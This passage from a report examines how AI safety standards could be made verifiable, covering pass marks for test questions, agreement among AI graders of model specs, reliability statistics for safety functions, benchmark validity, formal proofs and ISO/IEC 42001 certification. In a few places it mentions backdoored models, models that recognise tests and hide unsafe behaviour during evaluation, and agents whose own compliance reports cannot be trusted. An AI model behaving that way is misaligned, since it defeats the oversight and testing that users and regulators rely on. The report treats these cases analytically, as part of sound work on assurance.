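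The standard gives no reason for choosing 90 per cent. Because the figure is an average over all the risks, a model can pass even if it does very badly on one of them. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on terrorism and extremism. If it contains exactly 50 out of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that gave a harmful answer to every one of those would lose only 2.5 percentage points and could still pass comfortably. A separate minimum for each risk would solve this but require larger samples.

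The provider must have a procedure for repeating its in-house assessment after "important" updates, but the standard does not define "important". The provider must also refresh the question banks at least once a month, which makes it harder to train a model on the test but also harder to compare results from different months.

All these figures measure whether the model's replies to test questions contain listed content or are refusals. They do not measure what the model would do as an agent, or why it replied as it did. Two other requirements in the standard touch on alignment. Providers must use technical measures to make output respond better to "the intent of users' input", and they must regularly inspect the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behaviour. Under the annex, the assessor checks for documented measures in both cases, and also for inspection records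 in the case of backdoors. Although the standard sets figures for the test questions, it sets none for how well the model must follow intent or how many backdoors an inspection must be able to find.

### Whether longer texts help

A committee might respond to vague terms by writing more. AI companies have already done so in documents that describe how their models should behave, notably OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI presents the Model Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call it a "north star" that OpenAI keeps working to bring its systems closer to. A product has to meet a standard's requirements on the day of the test, so a standard cannot be a goal that products approach over time. But both documents are serious attempts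 to describe good conduct, so it is useful to know whether graders can apply them.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looks for where such texts fail. The researchers took a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had shown in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs and had AI models write requests in which the two values conflict. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud would definitely cut its IT costs by 50 per cent. After filtering, more than 300,000 distinct scenarios remained. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value. In more than 70,000 scenarios, most of the models diverged substantially.

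The researchers then used three AI models to grade answers from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five answers failed in 1.1 per cent of a random sample of scenarios, and in 5.1 per cent of scenarios where the five models disagreed strongly. Five very different answers ought to include at least one good one, so these joint failures may point to a problem in the Model Spec itself. Zhang and colleagues read such cases and found contradictions. Under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions, but they should also restrict risky information. When a request could come from a researcher or a criminal, answering may break the rule on risky information, and refusing may break the rule on assuming good intentions.

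They also found gaps in the text. In one case, a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, and all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some also suggested safe alternatives, while others only refused. The graders passed every response because the text gave them no basis for preferring the helpful refusals.

The most important result for a standard is how much the graders agreed. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent and OpenAI's o3 35.5 per cent. Pairs of graders agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of the answers, with an average of 72 per cent. Graders who flagged answers at random at these rates would agree about 52 per cent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, the usual correction for chance agreement, divides the agreement beyond chance (72 minus 52) by the most that was possible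 (100 minus 52), which gives 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to different readings of the text. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 passed the answer because it contained no false statements, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out established science violated factual accuracy. Both readings are reasonable, and an accredited laboratory could adopt either.

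These scenarios were deliberately difficult, so graders would presumably agree more often about everyday requests. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested the documents more systematically. It split texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements and used GPT-4.1 to write test prompts, keeping 20 for each statement, or 2,360 in all. Sixteen models answered them. The main measure was whether a developer's model satisfied that developer's own text when the same model acted as judge, which is a very lenient test. Anthropic's model passed 81.6 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 75.9 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. These scores don't rank the models fairly, because each was tested against a different text, and Google's was a 2022 list of rules for Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot.

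Two statements from OpenAI's document show the trade-off a committee would face. One requires refusals to be short, usually a single sentence with a brief apology and no preaching. Ahmed and colleagues found this easy to judge, though hardly anyone's safety depends on it. The other requires the model to try to prevent imminent physical harm, but also to admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges applied this wording correctly and marked them as non-compliant, which was an absurd result. So a clause can be verifiable and still measure the wrong thing, and a model trained to pass it might be worse in an emergency than one that failed.

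Better definitions reduce disagreement but have not removed it. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave AI judges long, detailed definitions of harmful content. These improved the labelling of harassment, but three frontier models still disagreed 191 times on a set of real conversations. More than 20 of these disagreements arose because a rule about slurs conflicted with an exception for education. The definitions also stated how cautious a judge should be, but "high" and "moderate" caution are vague in the same way as "sufficiently strong", so two models told to apply them could settle the same borderline case differently.

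The consistency of a single judge does not help much either. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that individual AI judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but differed substantially from one another across languages, especially about cultural sensitivity. A laboratory using one judge could therefore get steady results that a laboratory using another would not reproduce. The paper concluded that AI judges may be better suited to detecting clear, surface-level signs of danger than to assessing conduct that depends on context.

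*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) examines whether a judge model's verdicts on single rules agree with its verdict on the whole set. An answer that breaks one rule breaks the set, so a judge that finds a breach of one rule but passes the answer overall has made a logical error. Researchers can detect this error without knowing which verdict is right, which is useful because, according to the paper, OpenAI's Model Spec has no "ground truth". There is no collection of agreed verdicts that could be used to check a judge of conduct as a reference weight is used to check scales. A standards committee could build one by ruling on a few thousand difficult cases and publishing some of them as examples, though the work would be slow and contentious.

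The graders in all of this evidence were AI models. Trained human auditors might agree with each other more often, though the home-school case would probably divide them too, and they would be far slower and more expensive. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* considers how outsiders can tell whether a developer follows its own document. It distinguishes evidence from the model's behaviour from evidence about the developer's processes, and finds significant gaps in both.

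### Withholding approval when nobody agrees on a test

Koen Holtman, who has worked on the European committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act, thinks sceptics make too much of expert disagreement. If a committee's experts cannot agree on an evidence-based way to verify that a type of system is safe enough, the standard will include no way for that type of system to comply. Where the law requires compliance, the maker then cannot sell the system. On this view, the least predictable systems are the easiest for a committee to handle, because its experts will quickly agree that they have no method for verifying them.

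This is a good argument about standards that put the burden of proof on the maker. Suppose a standard for factory presses requires the maker to show, by one of the methods in an annex, that the protective equipment fails less than once in a million operations. If the annex contains no method for neural networks, a press that relies on a neural network cannot conform, so the committee has excluded such presses without having to decide how dangerous they are.

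The argument fails if the standard is a list of separate requirements. A committee with no test for hidden goals will, under clause 5.5, leave them out of the standard. The shop's agent can then satisfy the remaining clauses on refusals, stopping and activity logs, and the shop can truthfully claim conformity. In that case, disagreement makes conformity easier. The argument therefore depends largely on whether the committee first adopts a broad requirement to demonstrate safety, which an opponent can attack as unverifiable.

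Committee members also have interests. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft GB/T 45654-2025, and international committees also draw many of their experts from industry. Such members might readily exclude an eccentric product that nobody sells, but they are much less likely to approve a text to which their own general-purpose models can never conform. Holtman notes that the AI Act gives companies other legal options if they cannot follow the standards, but that these do not let them escape expert scrutiny. His argument works best for narrow, dangerous uses where an older technology is available, such as the light beam on the press.

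### Specifying the task instead of the values

Contributors to ITU's 2025 report *AI Standards for Global Impact* would avoid much of the problem by making the requirement about an agent's actions. They argue that agents often fail because people treat them like employees, with vague tasks and a lot of freedom. They would have people treat agents as regulated contractors instead, giving them very explicit tasks, letting them carry these out and requiring them to show that their actions complied. The contributors also doubt that good values are enough. An engineering manager and a product manager may disagree about a design without either having bad values, so an agent couldn't work out which design to build from society's values alone.

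This approach works rather well for the shop. The rule "Pay refunds of up to €100 on orders delivered in the past 30 days, once the warehouse has confirmed the return" has defined terms and thresholds, so an assessor can check every payment against the order records. A program could do the same before each payment and block any that broke the rule. The ITU contributors compare this to verifying software against a formal specification, which is a statement of what a program must do, precise enough for a computer to check. They point out that companies and projects have already formalised parts of tax law, building codes and financial regulation in this way. Because the check applies to each payment, it remains valid when the developer updates the model.

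But a specification protects people only from what its author thought of. A thief who returns a box of stones meets the refund rule if the warehouse confirms that the parcel arrived without opening it. The CPR example shows the opposite error, in which following the rule's wording prevents something good. Human contractors fill such gaps with common sense and some regard for the customer's interests, which are close to the values that the proposal was meant to make unnecessary. Honesty still matters too, because an agent's own report on how it complied is only as reliable as the agent is honest. The shop therefore needs a log that the agent cannot alter.

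Many people also buy a general-purpose agent because they do not want to specify everything. Someone who asks for help with a failing business cannot list the permitted steps in advance. The ITU report acknowledges that autonomy makes agents valuable but also reduces human oversight and creates a risk of misalignment. It proposes matching oversight to risk. Agents would make low-risk decisions alone, people would confirm high-risk ones, and an audit trail would record what happened. The report also warns that attackers may exploit the limits of human attention. An attacker could presumably bury one harmful request among hundreds of routine ones.

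A committee could turn a good part of this into "shall" clauses. The clauses would require whoever deploys an agent to write down its task, use technical controls to block actions outside that task, keep a log the agent cannot change, and name the decisions that need a person's approval. Assessors could check all four. For the refund agent, these clauses would prevent most of the serious harm, whatever the model's aims. But if an agent had access to a company's email, code and bank account and was told to "improve the business", they would permit nearly everything a badly aligned model might try to do.

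## What tests can establish about an AI system

Engineers who design emergency shut-down systems have long had pass marks, which the AI standards lack. The best known are in IEC 61508, a functional safety standard first published in 1998 and last revised in 2010. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of permitted failure rates.

Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor rises dangerously once every two years on average, and a safety function should then close a valve. If the owner and the authorities can accept an explosion no more than once in 1,000 years, the function may fail at most once in 500 demands, which makes it safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2). *Functional Safety*, a lecture text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (Lundteigen, 2026), explains that the level applies to the function and not to all the equipment that performs it. The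 maximum failure rate depends on an estimate of how often the danger arises and a decision about how much harm is acceptable. A shop could supply both for its refund agent, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot easily do so, because people keep finding new uses for it.

IEC 61508 measures failures per demand for functions needed less than once a year, and per hour for the rest. In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) calculated how much failure-free operation is enough to show such rates at 95 per cent confidence.

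| Level | Failures per demand | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Under 1 in 10 | 30 | Under 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | Under 1 in 100 | 300 | Under 1 in 1 million | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | Under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Under 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | Under 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Under 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

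### How many trials a pass mark needs

If a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance that all n trials succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, every p for which this chance is below 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that a system fails less than once in a million trials, the tester therefore needs about three million trials without a failure, or 4.6 million for 99 per cent confidence. China's GB/T 45654-2025 uses samples of 1,000 replies, which are large enough for its 90 per cent pass mark, but a system with a perfect score on one sample could still fail 0.3 per cent of the time.

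A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so the tester would then need 4.7 million trials in total. Good systems will often fail a test that allows no failures. A system that fails once in two million trials is twice as good as required, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing three million trials without a failure. Even a system ten times as good as required would fail the test about a quarter of the time. A committee can make the test fairer by allowing a few failures, but then it has to require more trials.

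In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that an observer with no prior knowledge of a program, who has watched it run for some time without failure, should think it has an even chance of failing within the next period of the same length. After 1,000 hours without a failure, for example, the observer can be only about 50% confident that the program will run for another 1,000 without one. Much greater confidence requires other evidence, such as knowledge of how the program was designed.

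For the most critical systems, testers would have to wait impractically long to see a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

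Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system needs to respond only once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the required testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. They thought this exception was of little use for aircraft controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second. A chatbot is closer to the exception. If a test conversation takes ten seconds, 1,000 copies of the model can complete three million of them in under nine hours. Agents can take much longer to test. If each task takes a day, 1,000 copies would need about eight years to complete three million tasks.

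Someone must also decide whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli noted that this can take longer than running the test. A person who spent a minute on each of three million conversations would need 50,000 hours, nearly 30 years of full-time work. An AI judge could do most of this. If it wrongly flagged one good answer in 1,000, people would have only 3,000 answers to check. But Ladkin's calculation holds only if every failure is detected. If the judge missed half of the failures at random, the upper bound would double to 6/n, which is tolerable. If it could not detect a certain kind of failure, such as a subtle flaw in a program, the rate of that kind would remain unknown however many trials were run.

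### Where the assumptions fail

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent, the system stays the same, and the test inputs resemble those in use. All three assumptions are hard to justify for general-purpose models.

Testers rarely think of three million separate requests. They might write 1,000 and have a program vary the names and wording of each one 3,000 times. If all versions of a request pass or fail together, the test contains only 1,000 independent trials, and the upper bound is 0.3 per cent instead of one in a million. The correct bound usually lies between these two figures, but readers cannot tell where if a report gives only the number of prompts.

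Memory also makes trials depend on each other. Ladkin accepts the calculation for software that returns to a defined starting state after every use, as some protection systems in nuclear power plants do. A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh comes close to this, but an agent that keeps notes from week to week does not, because an early mistake may affect everything it does later. The tester would have to count the agent's entire period of use as one trial. Ladkin describes the same problem with operating systems, where one trial runs from start-up to shut-down and the same sequence of inputs hardly ever occurs twice.

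Having a second model check the first may well make a system safer, but it lets developers avoid large numbers of trials only if they know that the two models' mistakes are independent. If each model misses one dangerous request in 1,000, independence would mean that both miss the same request only once in a million times, and a few thousand trials of each model would be enough. Butler and Finelli examined this argument for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. They concluded that testers can establish independence only by measuring how often the programs fail together, which takes as many trials as testing the combined system. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that they describe, 27 versions of a program each received a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini,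 is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. AI models trained on much the same text probably share even more of their weaknesses, so multiplying their failure rates would exaggerate how much a second model helps.

Updates break the assumption that the system stays the same. Even a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no limit to how much a bad repair could reduce reliability. They thought confidence could be regained only by running the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. A developer that retrains its model every month would therefore need three million new trials a month, unless it could show that the change had not affected the tested behaviour. A conventional programmer can sometimes show this by pointing to the lines that changed, but a model's developer cannot, because retraining may alter any of the model's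 parameters.

A program's behavior depends as much on its surroundings as on its software. Ladkin tells of a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. An agent that reads websites and calls other companies' software has many more such dependencies, and most of them can change without the developer's knowledge.

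Differences between test inputs and real ones may be the most serious problem. Ladkin gives the example of software with a maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on. A new user's inputs match the historical record except that they occasionally include this combination, and the software then fails repeatedly despite its excellent record. A model with a backdoor would behave the same way. Attackers make this problem worse because they look for inputs that cause failures, so even a failure rate of one in a million offers little protection against someone who can find that one input. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, warns that advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation. Navaie concludes that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance about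 a general-purpose system, because the range of possible inputs has no practical limit.

Large tests are still useful. Three million trials can show that a model rarely gives dangerous answers to the kinds of question in the test, and a single failure can disprove a claim that it never does. A narrow system can come much closer to meeting the assumptions. The shop could restart its refund agent for every customer, freeze the model for a year and draw test cases at random from past claims. The resulting bound would be reasonably trustworthy for claims from ordinary customers, but not for claims from fraudsters.

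### What IEC 61508 requires of software

IEC 61508 applies its failure rates to whole safety functions, which always include some hardware, rather than to software alone, because software does not wear out at random as hardware does. A software fault is there from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. For software, the standard uses its safety integrity levels (SILs) to set how much care programmers must take. According to Lundteigen's text, it highly recommends a suitable programming language and certified tools for a new program at every level, but a systematic check of error-prone parts of the code only at SIL 3 and SIL 4.

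Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting AI in safety functions. The standard calls for a correct specification, but a trained model's specification is only implicit in its training data. It also calls for a design simple enough to understand, reviewable code and predictable behaviour, which are all difficult to show for a neural network. The TS 22440 series is meant to fill this gap. Until it does, designers can at least keep the AI outside the safety function, as with the light beam on the factory press.

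Careful development is weaker evidence of reliability than its advocates often suggest. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had produced a sufficiently reliable product in each of n earlier projects. For an observer with no other information, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next product will not be reliable enough. The formula favors AI developers, because it assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones and that the earlier products are known to have been reliable. A frontier model is new by definition, and its predecessor may have been in use for only a few months.

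### Accuracy and robustness in the EU's AI Act

Even a perfect test would not determine how good the result has to be. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, which can significantly affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", but it gives no figures for that level.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, identify four choices left to the developer: which measures to use, how to balance them, what data to test on, and where to set the threshold. Their example is an app that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and claims 99.8 per cent accuracy. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 moles are melanomas. An app that labels every mole healthy is right 9,980 times, or 99.8 per cent, but never finds a cancer. A second app finds 19 of the 20 melanomas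 but also raises 300 false alarms. Only the second app is useful, although its accuracy is lower, at about 97 per cent.

Recall, the share of melanomas that an app finds, is 0 per cent for the first app and 95 per cent for the second. But recall ignores false alarms, and the second app's precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, is only 6 per cent. The developer has to decide how many needless appointments one early diagnosis is worth, and combining recall and precision into one score only hides that decision. With only 20 melanomas in the sample, finding 19 is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 75 to nearly 100 per cent. If few of the patients had dark skin, the result is also weak evidence of how well the app works for such patients.

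How well an app must perform depends on what it replaces. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that an app should perform better than dermatologists if it takes over their yearly check-ups. A lower level of performance may be enough if the app only supplements visits to a family doctor.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think common thresholds are missing because uses vary too much, scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates or trade-offs, and European standards bodies usually avoid hard ethical questions. The European draft standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still being written in January 2026, and they expected it to explain how to select and document measures while leaving the decisions to developers. They also conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work. This is convincing for all high-risk systems together, but much less so for a single use, since a committee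 of dermatologists and patients could surely agree on a minimum recall for melanoma apps. The two more specific documents in preparation cover computer vision and language processing, which are technologies rather than uses. Computer vision includes both number-plate readers and melanoma apps.

Robustness, which broadly means that a system keeps performing well when its inputs change, raises similar problems. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that the word means little until somebody specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable, and against which changes. They compare two medical systems that look very similar. Both used the same general type of neural network to detect disease in images, and the developers of both measured how well the system separated the sick from the healthy before and after a change. One system looked for kidney cancer in tissue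 slides, and its developers tested it against six kinds of deliberate manipulation, each at three strengths. The other looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Because the two tests involved different changes, either system could pass its own test and still fail the kind used for the other.

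The European Commission's request for standards calls for concrete, verifiable specifications that take context into account where relevant. A report from the Commission's own research centre favours a small number of requirements that apply to all sectors but are still "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues consider that combination hardly feasible. They propose general standards with specific ones for each field beneath them, and a repository where developers can suggest new tests. The repository would help with tests that go out of date, but its suggestions would only be informative until someone turned them into requirements through the usual slow process.

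### Whether benchmarks measure the right thing

A test can give repeatable results without being valid, that is, without measuring what people use it to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that a benchmark can keep producing the same score while leaving out much of what it is meant to cover. A committee in a hurry might still take an existing benchmark and add a pass mark, because two laboratories can run the same questions and get the same score, which is most of what a verifiable requirement needs.

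The most extensive evidence comes from *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of language-model benchmarks. It began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and further screening left 522. A group of 29 experts divided these among themselves and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, only 16 per cent of the 445 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 27 per cent chose at least some of their material by convenience sampling, that is, by taking whatever was easy to get.

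Both the score and its margin of error matter for a pass mark. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, the pass mark is 90 per cent, and a model gets 184 right. Its score is 92 per cent, but the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so its true rate might well be below the pass mark. More questions would reduce the margin of error, but if they came from whatever exam papers were available, the sample would still not represent what users ask. *EvalSafetyGap* rightly cautions that differences reported without error margins are not necessarily due to chance.

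Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. They recommend using measures based on probability and stating explicitly what cannot be measured. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied two checks from psychology to 56 benchmarks. The first, convergent validity, requires scores to agree with those from other tests of the same property. If two honesty benchmarks ranked the same models in opposite orders, at least one would be measuring something else. The second, discriminant validity, requires scores to differ from those for other properties. An honesty benchmark that ranked models exactly as a mathematics exam did would probably be measuring general ability. The study identified safety benchmarks that do not fully capture the concepts they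 are supposed to measure.

A standards committee could require both checks before it adopted a benchmark. This would take little extra work, since developers already have their models' scores on many benchmarks. The checks would expose some bad tests, although two benchmarks may agree because they share a flaw.

### Proof instead of testing

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, so the 3/n rule does not apply to it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that safety should rest on such proofs. The approach has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI system meets the specification within the model.

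In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini identified two weaknesses of proofs about software. One was that proofs may contain errors, which they expected better techniques to reduce. That has largely happened, because a computer can now check every step. AI has also removed much of the labour. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) that dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, did the work in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

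A proof still has the other weakness, which is that it applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and the real ones may differ. Mathematicians don't have this problem because a theorem about numbers is not a model of anything else. Fermat's Last Theorem also fits on one line, and everybody agrees what it means. Bridge engineers can allow for a poor model by making the beams thicker, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no obvious equivalent.

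For the refund agent, almost all that is missing is a formal statement of what "safe" means. A programmer can write one from the shop's refund rule, and AI could probably then prove that the payment program enforces it. The proof would cover everything the agent might ask the program to do, including requests that no tester thought of. It would not show that the warehouse had looked inside the parcel, because that happens outside the program.

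Proofs about the model itself face a further obstacle, because the statement to be proved may be false. Nobody can prove that a model never explains how to make a poisonous gas if some strange wording gets it to do so, and for present models such wordings very probably exist. In that case, a prover can at most find a counterexample. Tamponi and colleagues note that formal methods already provide proofs for neural networks, but under restrictive assumptions. For example, an engineer may be able to prove that no change of less than 1 per cent in the brightness of any pixel will alter the classification of a given X-ray. That proof does not cover a new scanner or a different patient.

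A committee could still usefully require proofs for the conventional programs around a model. For example, a clause might require a computer-checked proof that the payment program enforces the written refund rule, and any two assessors who ran the same checker would reach the same verdict. A committee cannot yet write such a clause for honesty, because the clause would need a mathematical definition of what the model believes and of what a customer will understand from its reply.

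## Standards for the organisation and the audits that check them

When nobody can measure a property such as honesty, a regulator can still set rules for how a company works. ISO/IEC 42001 takes this approach to AI, and American food inspectors adopted it in the 1990s. They had long checked meat by sight and smell, which do not reveal bacteria, and laboratory results sometimes arrived after the meat had left the plant. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture ordered meat and poultry plants to identify where hazards could arise and choose the steps at which to control them. The plants also had to set a limit for each step, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and record whether they met it.

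### When regulating the process works

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, compare this approach with the usual alternatives of prescribing a technology or setting a required result. Prescribing a technology works best when firms are similar and change slowly. Setting a result works when the regulator can measure it cheaply. When firms vary and results are hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for making firms plan, because a firm knows more about its own hazards than an inspector does. Frontier AI fits this description well, since developers change their methods every few months and nobody has a reliable measure of a model's aims.

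A firm may know its hazards and still ignore them, so Coglianese and Lazer model its incentives. Without regulation, a firm plans if it expects to gain more from carrying out the plan than the planning costs. It then carries out the plan if doing so turns out to be profitable. Sometimes planning looks too expensive although the plan would pay for itself, and the regulator then only has to enforce the planning. Massachusetts relied on this in a law that makes firms plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but leaves them free to ignore the plan. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

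If M is negative, the regulator has to enforce the plan as well. M may be negative for an AI developer's search for hidden goals, because the result could delay a launch.

Enforcement can also discourage firms from looking for hazards. Suppose a company sees a 10 per cent chance that a study of its operations will save it $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the company will pay up to that much for it. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the study reveals a hazard the regulator would force the company to fix for $2 million, the expected gain falls to minus $100,000, and the company is better off without the study. A standard that obliges AI developers to fix the hazards they find therefore has to specify how thoroughly they must search, and somebody has to be able to recognise a poor search.

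Food inspectors found this difficult. The Food and Drug Administration, which oversees seafood, visited fish processors once a year. On about half of the visits, the production line the inspectors had chosen was not running, so they could only read the paperwork. When the USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Even so, the share of meat samples with Salmonella fell by about 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product, after the new rules took effect. Illnesses from seven kinds of bacteria fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these before-and-after comparisons do not rule out other causes.

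The USDA also set limits for Salmonella and E. coli in the meat, so inspectors could detect contamination even at a plant whose records were in order. Auditors would have no such check on a developer's plan for preventing hidden goals in an AI system. Coglianese and Lazer add that a regulator that cannot set a required result may, for the same reasons, be unable to recognise good management.

### From accreditation to surveillance

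Suppose the company that makes the shop's refund agent wants a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001. It hires a certification body, a business that audits management systems for a fee. Certification bodies can generally issue certificates without accreditation, but careful customers may not accept those certificates, so the company would be wise to choose an accredited body. Accreditation means that a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, has examined the certification body's competence and watched some of its audits.

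ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for certification bodies. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for bodies that certify AI management systems, on the grounds that their auditors need specialised knowledge of matters such as data quality and transparency. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) calls this "a new certification market", so few auditors can have much experience of it.

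The audit has two stages. The auditors first read the company's documents, confirm which activities the certificate will cover and decide whether the company is ready. They then return to check that staff do what the documents require. If the company's procedure calls for red teaming before every release, the auditors might pick three of the past year's releases, ask for the reports and interview the engineers who signed them. Because they check only a sample, they could miss that a fourth release has no report. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 that ISO (2025) put to a vote has a binding annex on audit time, presumably to stop certification bodies from competing by offering ever shorter visits.

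Auditors record each breach of a requirement as a nonconformity. A major one, such as the lack of any risk assessment, blocks the certificate until the company has corrected it. For a minor one, such as a single missing record, the company needs only an acceptable plan for correcting it. Somebody who took no part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate, which normally lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit and do a fuller one before renewal. If the company stops meeting the requirements, the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

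A certificate means that the company's management system meets ISO/IEC 42001 for the activities and sites listed. It does not mean that the refund agent is safe, or that the red teaming was demanding enough to find anything. A developer could limit the certificate's scope to its customer-service chatbot and leave out its most capable model. ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not allow companies to put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, because buyers might think the product had passed a test. Visitors to a developer's website could easily misread a badge there in the same way.

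### Whether certified organisations do better

ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, lets a firm set its own pollution targets, much as ISO/IEC 42001 lets a developer set its own criteria for acceptable risk. Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied nearly 3,700 American facilities that fall under the Clean Air Act and concluded that the certified ones, as a group, complied with the law better than they would have without certification. The comparison accounted for each facility's earlier record and for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification. In *Covenants with weak swords*, they found that among more than 3,000 major sources of air pollution, certified facilities cut their emissions more than the others. The title refers to ISO 14001's weak monitoring and sanctions, so the result is rather encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001.

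There is more evidence on OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard and the forerunner of ISO 45001. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for American workplaces. They matched each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one and compared how the two changed over time. Suppose both began with 10 injuries a year, and injuries fell to 6 at the certified workplace and 7.5 at its match. The estimated effect of certification would be only the difference of 1.5, or 20 per cent of 7.5.

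Viswanathan and colleagues also estimated an effect of that size for all injuries and illnesses. Their sample included roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*. BSI sells certification, and "proven" in its title is too strong because the study could match workplaces only on what the records contained. The certified workplaces had fewer injuries to begin with, so a simple comparison with uncertified ones would have exaggerated the effect.

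*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified Danish workplaces with 12,297 similar ones. The certified workplaces had 14 per cent fewer severe accidents than the others two years before they received the certificate and 15 per cent fewer three years afterwards, so the gap barely changed. Safer workplaces may have been more likely to apply, or the certified workplaces may have become safer while preparing for the audit. If preparation made them safer, the standard would have helped, but the later surveillance audits would have added little.

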